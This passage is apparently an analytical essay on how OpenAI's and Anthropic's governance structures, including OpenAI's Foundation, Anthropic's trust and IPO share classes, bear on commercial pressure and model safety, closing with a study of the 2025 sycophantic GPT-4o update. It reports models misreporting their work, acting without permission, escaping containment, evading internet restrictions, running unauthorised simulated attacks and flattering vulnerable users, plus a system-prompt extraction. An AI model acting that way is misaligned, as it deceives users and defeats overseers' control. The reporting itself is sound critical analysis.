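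This gap is understandable, since the attorneys general could hardly have put a charity's committee in charge of every product and pricing decision, and investors would probably not have accepted it. Under the 2019 partnership, however, the duty to the mission took precedence in everything the company did. OpenAI kept that priority for dangerous models but gave it up for ordinary commercial decisions, including most of those that could make a chatbot less truthful.

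### Whether the mission and the business advance together

OpenAI defends the new structure by arguing that it "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together", as Taylor wrote. On this view, the company's success raises the value of the Foundation's shares, which lets the Foundation spend more on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. The Foundation committed $25 billion to these two areas. One could add that a company with no money would have little influence over AI development, and that people benefit from the useful products they buy.

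The claim that commercial success advances the mission correctly describes how the Foundation gets its money, but it does not help much when a decision would earn money and harm users. The two attorneys general evidently believed such conflicts could arise, since they made OpenAI exclude stockholders' interests from safety decisions.

Jennings said she aimed to give the nonprofit's safety mission priority over profit, preserve the nonprofit's control, and secure fair treatment for it, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. She did not try to restore the old structure or manage the company's products. She and Bonta achieved a great deal relative to the December 2024 plan. The nonprofit kept the power to choose directors, gained an explicit power to halt releases, and received a stake reportedly worth more than four times the one first discussed, though OpenAI's valuation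 had also risen.

Opponents of the settlement are divided. Not For Private Gain, in a statement signed by a former OpenAI employee and three outside advocates, calls the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission. It mainly objects that the nonprofit, which used to manage the whole company, now has a veto over one kind of decision. It also regrets that OpenAI dropped a promise to reserve AGI for the nonprofit to govern. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have chosen not to sell AGI at all.

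The consumer group Public Citizen took a harder line, calling the restructuring "impermissible" because, in its view, it subordinated the nonprofit to the business. On this reading, the Foundation's control is illusory because a charity whose directors also run the company, and whose wealth is almost entirely company shares, will never use its powers against the company. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford professor of law and business, takes a different view. He says in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the safety committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

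The sceptics are right about the directors' incentives, but "illusory" is too strong. The Foundation's powers are set out in documents that two attorneys general can enforce, and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A majority of the Foundation's board could legally resist a dangerous release. Whether a majority would want to depends on the seven or eight directors themselves.

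### Musk's lawsuit, the stock market listing and the Foundation's money

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI was entitled to make these changes. According to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), he claimed that Altman and others had betrayed the nonprofit's mission in pursuit of profit. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, so it never considered whether they had. OpenAI won, but neither the verdict nor the evidence Musk presented settles whether it kept its promises.

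The verdict leaves the attorneys general as the most likely people to enforce the mission. California agreed not to object to the restructuring provided the information OpenAI gave it was accurate and complete, and it reserved its other rights. If OpenAI misled the state, Bonta or a successor could presumably reopen the matter.

The verdict also removed one obstacle to a stock market listing. Within weeks OpenAI was preparing the paperwork with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and hoped to list as early as September, according to a Reuters report cited in Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026). In June OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), which lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it.

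A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control. It is not on the memorandum's list of actions that need the Foundation's approval, and OpenAI can sell shares to the public without giving them a vote in the election of directors. But a listed company reports its revenue every quarter, and its share price falls when revenue is lower than investors expected. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. As a private company, OpenAI could in principle explain such a shortfall to a few large investors, but after a listing it would have to explain it to all its shareholders, including its own staff.

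The Foundation would lose more than almost anyone else if OpenAI's share price fell. On December 1, 2026, the New York Times reported on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. According to the report, as quoted by Slashdot, the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. About $140.2 billion of this was equity, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares, probably the warrant. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

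The OpenAI Foundation has nearly all its wealth in OpenAI, which gives it a strong reason to protect the company's value. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost it about $14 billion on its equity alone, compared with the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 to grant over the following year. It will probably have to sell shares to honour its $25 billion commitment, and a listing would give it a market to sell them in. So the Foundation, which is meant to restrain OpenAI's pursuit of profit, has its own reasons to want a successful IPO.

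The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024. In 2025, the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. That is a tiny fraction of its $167 billion in assets, though it received its new stake only two months before the end of the year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元* reports that it has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

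These sums are little evidence of whether the Foundation influences ChatGPT. A foundation could give billions to hospitals while the company it controls sold a misleading product. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that people tend to focus on the money, but that an equally important question is "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned".

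### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of safety concerns. The model was designed to handle complex tasks with less human help, and was to be released in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. According to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, OpenAI's researchers tested the model's alignment, meaning how faithfully it does what people intend, and found it more deceptive than the previous version. At times it failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

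The press reports give no figures for how much worse the model was. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn’t quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that safety involved a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model had improved on "laziness", or slackening when a task becomes difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

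Profit incentives could affect how a model behaves. Customers pay for finished work, so a developer has a commercial reason to reward a model for finishing. A model trained this way may learn to carry on when it should stop and ask, or to report success when it has failed. OpenAI has not said that this happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the company planned further research into the causes of the model's problems.

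No one has established who made the final decision, either. The company announced it, and Jain, an employee, explained it. The reports by CNA, Mint and Rai do not mention the Foundation's committee. The committee may have ordered the company to stop, approved a decision that managers had already made, or had no part in it. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to object, in which case the committee influenced the decision without using its power. Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's decisions on releases, and such a record would show who made this one.

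The decision was separate from another safety measure OpenAI took that month. On September 20 an AI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training and some other uses of its most capable models. Mint reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved, and InfoCity reports that the suspension did not affect it.

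OpenAI kept releasing models. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. At the developer conference that opened the day after the announcement, it upgraded Sol, its cheaper model for everyday work, to GPT-6.1, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. It also kept the base of the shelved model for further training. On November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as a frontier model for customers' hardest projects, and priced it 20% below GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's accompanying *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on a form of deception, so the company was at least still testing for deception.

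OpenAI therefore went without an improved flagship for two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have launched. The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage in a fiercely competitive market when its revenue had reportedly stopped growing, but customers could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. No source attributes the revenue shortfall to the missing model.

A company with ordinary shareholders might well have made the same choice, because businesses do not want to pay for an assistant that claims to have run tests it never ran. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny because two of its models had escaped containment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Another incident would have embarrassed any company, especially one preparing to sell shares to the public. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety,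 but it is weak evidence that the Foundation made it do so.

The previous model's release was arguably a harder test. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The Foundation's committee had the power to halt that release too. The stronger safeguards may have been sufficient, but a committee prepared to put the mission before any commercial interest would at least have faced a difficult decision.

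GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly on truthfulness because it misreported its own work. Customers would probably discover this eventually and be annoyed, so honesty and revenue both favoured holding the model back. But if a model praises a poor business plan, the customer may never discover that the praise was undeserved, or may not mind. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra do not mention any test for undeserved praise.

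## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic could design its structure almost from scratch, whereas OpenAI's present structure came from a series of bargains between a charity and its investors. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020, started a for-profit company the next year, and in 2023 gave outsiders with no stake in the company the right to choose part of its board. "They could have chosen whatever structure they wanted," says Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has criticised both companies, in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

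### The 2023 design

The five trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold Class T shares, a special class that lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the number of directors they elect was to grow from one of five to two and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in September 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years.

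The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim and has no beneficiaries, whereas most trusts look after property for particular people. The trustees must make sure that Anthropic strikes the same balance between profit and the public interest that the law already requires of a public benefit corporation's directors, so the Trust does not put the mission first. It does change who judges the directors. Ordinary stockholders may vote against a director who gives up profit for the public's sake, but the trustees, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, gain nothing from a higher share price.

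The trustees still depend on the company in several ways. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, but must first consult the directors and the chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. They also receive advance notice of certain major actions, but this notice does not give them a veto.

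Anthropic wanted the Trust's members to concentrate on extreme events, and on whether the company's leaders had reason to check a model for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market. It did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. If the Trust works as described, a decision to make Claude a little more flattering would almost never reach them.

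The trustees could change the Trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the Trust could elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change or remove the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this supermajority provision a "failsafe" and said that the required threshold would rise as the Trust gained power. It described the arrangement as an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

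### Appointing the directors

An earlier version of the Trust was due to elect its first director in 2023. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees formed a majority until April 14, 2026, after the Trust had added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethicist who traced these appointments in a forum comment, answers "Kinda" when asking whether the Trust elects a majority. Kreps left on May 22. Because the Trust's appointees had a majority of only one, his departure would have left them equal in number to the other directors until the Trust filled the seat.

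Anthropic kept its promise well over a year early. But for two and a half years after the announcement, directors the Trust had not chosen could outvote, or at least block, those it had chosen. Anthropic defended the gradual start by arguing that young companies work best with few people to consult. That may be true, but it also meant that the Trust had the least power while the company was establishing its practices.

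The trustees have changed more than the board. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only one of the original five who remains. Paul Christiano, the best-known AI safety researcher among the original trustees, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. By late October one seat was empty, and Shah's fellow trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

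### The share classes in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other insiders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
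| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | None |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

Class N therefore means nearly the opposite of what it means at OpenAI, where the Foundation's Class N shares carry control.

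The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders' share and the Class A shares elect the other three, so in practice the founders choose them. Two of the three are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair. The founders decide by majority how to vote their share, and new stock issues cannot dilute it. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in that vote.

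NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. It would have to persuade the four directors it elects to do so, or replace them with people who would. Even if dismissed, Amodei might keep part of his power. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* lists resignation, death, selling too many shares and dismissal for "cause" as the grounds on which a founder can lose a place in the group that votes the Class F share. A founder dismissed only for losing the board's confidence would apparently stay in the group.

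Because the Trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The Trust is meant to make the board more independent of management, but its control of the board has allowed a manager to help nominate directors.

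Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee. It is less clear who would decide whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California is clearer because it gives a committee of the Foundation the right to halt a release.

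### Who can end the Trust now

Outside investors can no longer expect to end the Trust by themselves. Older accounts state that a supermajority of stockholders can end it, but under the new share classes, the founders' share outvotes all the other shares together in a general vote. The prospectus warns that holders of Class A "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders. Fried's June 2026 description of the power to end the Trust as a "kill switch" in the hands of investors is therefore out of date.

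Power has moved mainly to the people who work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Stokel-Walker writes that any change to the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. These accounts are consistent if the "limited matters" on which employees vote include the Trust's powers. On that reading, the founders would need support from others to abolish the Trust, and it would be hard for anyone to abolish it against their wishes.

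The founders' dominance of the general vote has two exceptions. If most of them cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares, so a split among the founders would let outside investors decide the result. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three sections with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the stockholder-elected directors in a single year. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have gone.

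Until then, the managers whom the Trust is supposed to oversee can apparently remove its powers with their staff's help. Anthropic's founders and employees might need only a vote to do this, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get their way in 2023.

### An experiment, a powerless body, or another Ben & Jerry's

Morley and his co-authors, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, defend it as a compromise between commitment and flexibility. If nobody could change the Trust, a design error or foolish trustees could permanently damage the company, but if it were easy to change, it would not survive once safety became expensive. Their solution was to make the Trust harder to change as the technology grew more powerful. This is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but Anthropic has never had to use the Trust as a safeguard, so it cannot have learned much about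 how well it works.

An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focused on the stockholders' right to override the trustees. Anthropic had said only that this required "sufficiently large supermajorities", and a trust that 60% of the votes can abolish is far weaker than one that only 90% can abolish. The critique also asked what it meant that the company and some long-standing stockholders could "enforce" the Trust. This power is probably less sinister than it sounds, because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to take its trustees to court, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement give that role to someone else. Stockholders could ask a court to hold the trustees to the Trust's purpose, but that purpose includes the public's interests as well as the stockholders'.

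Amazon and Google have an obvious interest in Anthropic's revenue, but their Class N shares normally carry no vote, which answers part of the objection. The rest concerns the founders and employees, who might overrule the Trust to help the company grow or because they sincerely thought the trustees were wrong. An outsider could find it hard to tell these motives apart.

Other critics doubt that the Trust would use its power even if nobody could take it away. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique of Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the company's governance as weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and criticises the Trust for appointing at least one director who has shown no concern with existential risk. Mowshowitz thinks that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and the backgrounds of the trustees and directors support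 him. Still, people who have run large companies may be better at standing up to a chief executive than AI researchers would be. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman were concerned about safety, but they could not make the dismissal last.

Fried and Idan Reiter, his co-author on the 2026 law paper, take the investors' perspective and warn of "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people with a mission and no accountability will harm both investors and the mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. According to Gioino, boycotts and lawsuits followed, seven American states sold nearly $1 billion of pension holdings, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26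 billion in market value over the next few months. The dispute is unlikely to have caused the whole loss. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell in Israel, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal and return, and they consider the OpenAI Foundation hardly more accountable than the directors who dismissed him. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they judge Anthropic "much less likely" to have a similar crisis. The Trust chooses only a majority of the board, some board decisions require a supermajority, and investors could remove the trustees' powers. Fried told Gioino that he expected trustees to "back off" if investors strongly disliked their plans. But anyone who wants the Trust to restrain profit-seeking will take this as a sign that it can't.

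The paper's comparison needs revising because it predates the founders' share. The trustees now have more reason to fear a conflict with the founders than with stock market investors. This makes Anthropic's mission safer if the founders care more about it than investors do, but puts it at greater risk if the founders go wrong. Anthropic is also now more like an ordinary technology company whose founders keep control, except that the Trust can still elect four directors against the founders' wishes.

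### What investors bought

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company had priced them at $83 the day before, above its announced range of $70 to $78, and it increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the offering at $81.34 billion, of which about $79 billion went to Anthropic before fees. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares in the company's own Public Benefit Fund amount to about 5% of Anthropic, so the whole company was worth very roughly $1.4 trillion at $83 a share.

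Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance profit with a mission might lead some investors to discount the stock. They may have done so, but this is hard to check because nobody knows what an otherwise identical company without the duty would have sold for. Still, the higher price and larger offering suggest that demand was strong despite the warnings in the prospectus.

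Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance", and that pursuing its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings allow Anthropic to give up profit but don't commit it to doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety.

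The prospectus does give examples. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and chose not to build "commercially attractive" models that generate images and video. Restricting Mythos Preview probably cost it some sales, though a wide release could have exposed it to lawsuits and regulation. The decision about images and video is weaker evidence. Anthropic says it wanted to save computing capacity for research and safety, but a company short of capacity might also skip a side product to serve its best customers.

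The share classes also give least protection against the pressure to pay for computing. They let a founder ignore stockholders who want more profit, but the company must still pay its suppliers. Mowshowitz estimates its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so the commitments equal about twelve years of sales at that rate. Revenue had grown by 45% in three months, which counted as a slowdown, and the payments will presumably be spread over many years. Even so, the company can meet them only if it keeps growing very fast or keeps raising money.

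The founders also have large fortunes at stake. Based on the holdings reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each sold about 3.4 million shares, worth some $280 million, and kept nearly 240 million, worth about $20 billion. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion. Under the new arrangement, the trustees, who have no such stake, share power with seven people who do.

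### Pausing, advertising and Claude's constitution

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy to pause developing more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Who Elected Anthropic*, a critical essay, quotes the company's explanation that if it stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The essay takes this to mean that Anthropic will not stop unless others do.

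Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, because a pause by one careful company could leave the most advanced models to careless ones. But Anthropic could have made the same argument when it made the pledge. A promise to stop is useful only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one when its competitors were close behind. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the prospectus. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

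Also in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, and advertisers would have no influence over the answers. The company argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spent with Claude, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. Anthropic gave up potential revenue, but the promise was also good marketing, and the company publicised it with a Super Bowl commercial that mocked advertising in chatbots.

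The month before, Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants the model to have. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is more direct evidence about the model's behaviour than anything about trustees or shares. The constitution tells Claude not to be sycophantic, and not to encourage people to use or rely on it more than is good for them. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship improves their lives and not because they feel compelled to. Anthropic also writes that Claude is central to its commercial success, which it regards as central to its mission, but that it does not want Claude to value this success for its own sake.

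This is a clear statement against training for engagement, which was Meta's stated goal for its AI characters. Claude may not live up to it, since raters may still prefer flattery. The sentence about commercial success could also cause problems, because if revenue serves the mission, a manager can defend almost any popular change to Claude as a contribution to safety research.

The Trust probably had little influence on these decisions. Anthropic made them all before the Trust's appointees became a majority in April, and it had said from the start that ordinary commercial strategy was outside the trustees' role. The founders' convictions and the way the company earns its money are more likely influences.

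Anthropic concentrated on business customers early. Sacra, an investor-research site, reports that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A bank that pays for Claude to check its software wants to hear about the faults, and its managers will eventually notice if Claude praises bad code. Anthropic often charges business customers by the amount of text Claude processes, so it profits from heavier use, but the customer sees the bill and can compare it with the work done. Advertising would also bring in less for Anthropic than for OpenAI, whose ChatGPT has a far larger consumer audience.

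The business model could therefore explain the advertising pledge and much of the constitution's advice on engagement without any influence from the Trust. It also fits the change of safety policy, since business customers can move to a competitor with a better model. The founders' values may still have had an effect, because people who disliked the incentives of social media may have chosen to sell to businesses for that reason. On flattery, their values and the company's commercial interests have mostly favoured the same behaviour, so their effects can't yet be told apart. That might change if sales to businesses slowed and advertising became the easiest way to pay for $800 billion of computing. When Anthropic made the pledge, it left open the possibility of reconsidering, and said only that it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to.

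## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has more to gain than Anthropic from pleasing people who pay little or nothing, because it has a large consumer audience. In April 2025 it released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two post-mortems, and dozens of its employees later talked to reporters, so the record of how the company came to release a sycophantic model is unusually full.

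### The release and the rollback

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI regularly updated its personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them in a single model. The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

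In its second post-mortem, on May 2, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Its early assessment was that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback, such as thumbs ratings, sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

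Before launch, the updated model did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. But some expert staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

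OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of the flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking their medication and could hear radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

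OpenAI's first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. In the second, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the safety tests that could stop a launch had dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

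A company under public criticism has an interest in presenting a bad decision as a technical mistake, so the post-mortems call for some caution. But OpenAI volunteered that its own testers had doubts, which makes its account more credible. Georgetown Law points out that OpenAI did not say who approved the release, publish the technical details of its fixes or arrange for outsiders to verify them.

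### How a reward for approval can favour flattery

The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI has not published its reward scores or weights. A user asks ChatGPT about her plan to leave a salaried job and open a café. A correcting answer says that the rent is higher than her likely takings, while a flattering one praises her courage and offers a few tips on decor. The main reward, which covers qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness, is 0.70 for the correcting answer and 0.60 for the flattering one. The gap is small because the flattering answer is polite, fluent and partly useful. The user-approval score, which is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, is 0.40 for the correcting answer and 0.80 for the flattering one.

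If the total reward is the main reward plus *w* times the approval score, the correcting answer gets 0.70 + 0.40*w* and the flattering one gets 0.60 + 0.80*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.25, and the flattering answer scores higher when *w* is larger.

| Answer | Main reward | User approval | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
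| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely and repeats this over many prompts, so even a score difference of 0.02 can change a model's behaviour. Engineers can therefore make a model flattering without intending to, by giving approval slightly too much weight.

Two changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. With an approval weight of 0.2, the correcting answer scores higher than the flattering one. It would also score higher if there were no reward for approval and another change to the training reduced the weight of the main reward from 1 to 0.7. With both changes, the correcting answer scores 0.57 and the flattering one 0.58. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong, which is roughly what OpenAI says happened.

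The same arithmetic suggests why standard tests might miss the problem. Suppose the right answer to a maths question gets a main reward of 0.90 and an approval score of 0.50, while a wrong answer that agrees with the user gets 0.20 and 0.80. The wrong answer would score higher overall only if the approval weight were above 2.3. A weight of 0.3 would therefore make advice about cafés worse without changing the maths scores. Flattery should appear first where the main reward is nearly the same for each answer, as with personal plans, creative work and other matters of judgement.

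Researchers have tested this mechanism more directly in controlled experiments, but it may not be the whole explanation. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt. According to him, OpenAI first instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone, then replaced this with an instruction to be direct and avoid flattery. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

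OpenAI has not published a comparison of models with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta gives much clearer evidence that rewarding approval changes behaviour, because its models differed only in the weight on "Love" reactions. The April update is more useful as evidence that such a change can pass a large company's checks and reach hundreds of millions of people.

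### What The New York Times found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some employees spoke with the company's approval, and others asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was controversial because colleagues who were used to judging research by how impressive it was did not see why usage mattered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, confirmed that the company paid attention to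 whether users returned, but said it did so because this showed that ChatGPT was useful.

The account of how OpenAI chose the April update relies mainly on unnamed staff. Engineers built many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred the responses of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found HH "off". According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

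OpenAI's second post-mortem confirms the good A/B results, the testers' unease and the decision to launch anyway. It lists "usage patterns" among the things the company's A/B tests measure, but does not mention that HH brought people back more often. That detail, which connects the choice of model to retention, relies on the four employees' account.

Some summaries go further than the reporting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, management approved the release "to prioritize engagement metrics". Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that performance metrics outweighed the testers' impressions, and they quote no one saying that executives released the update to increase use.

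The rollback did not end the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among the "last couple of" updates Altman publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost its improvements in maths, science and coding. Even after an embarrassing failure, then, OpenAI knowingly made a somewhat sycophantic model its default, though the reported reason was the model's abilities rather than growth.

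The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family. HH was available for only about four days, so it cannot explain most of the cases. The cases also don't show how common such crises are, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

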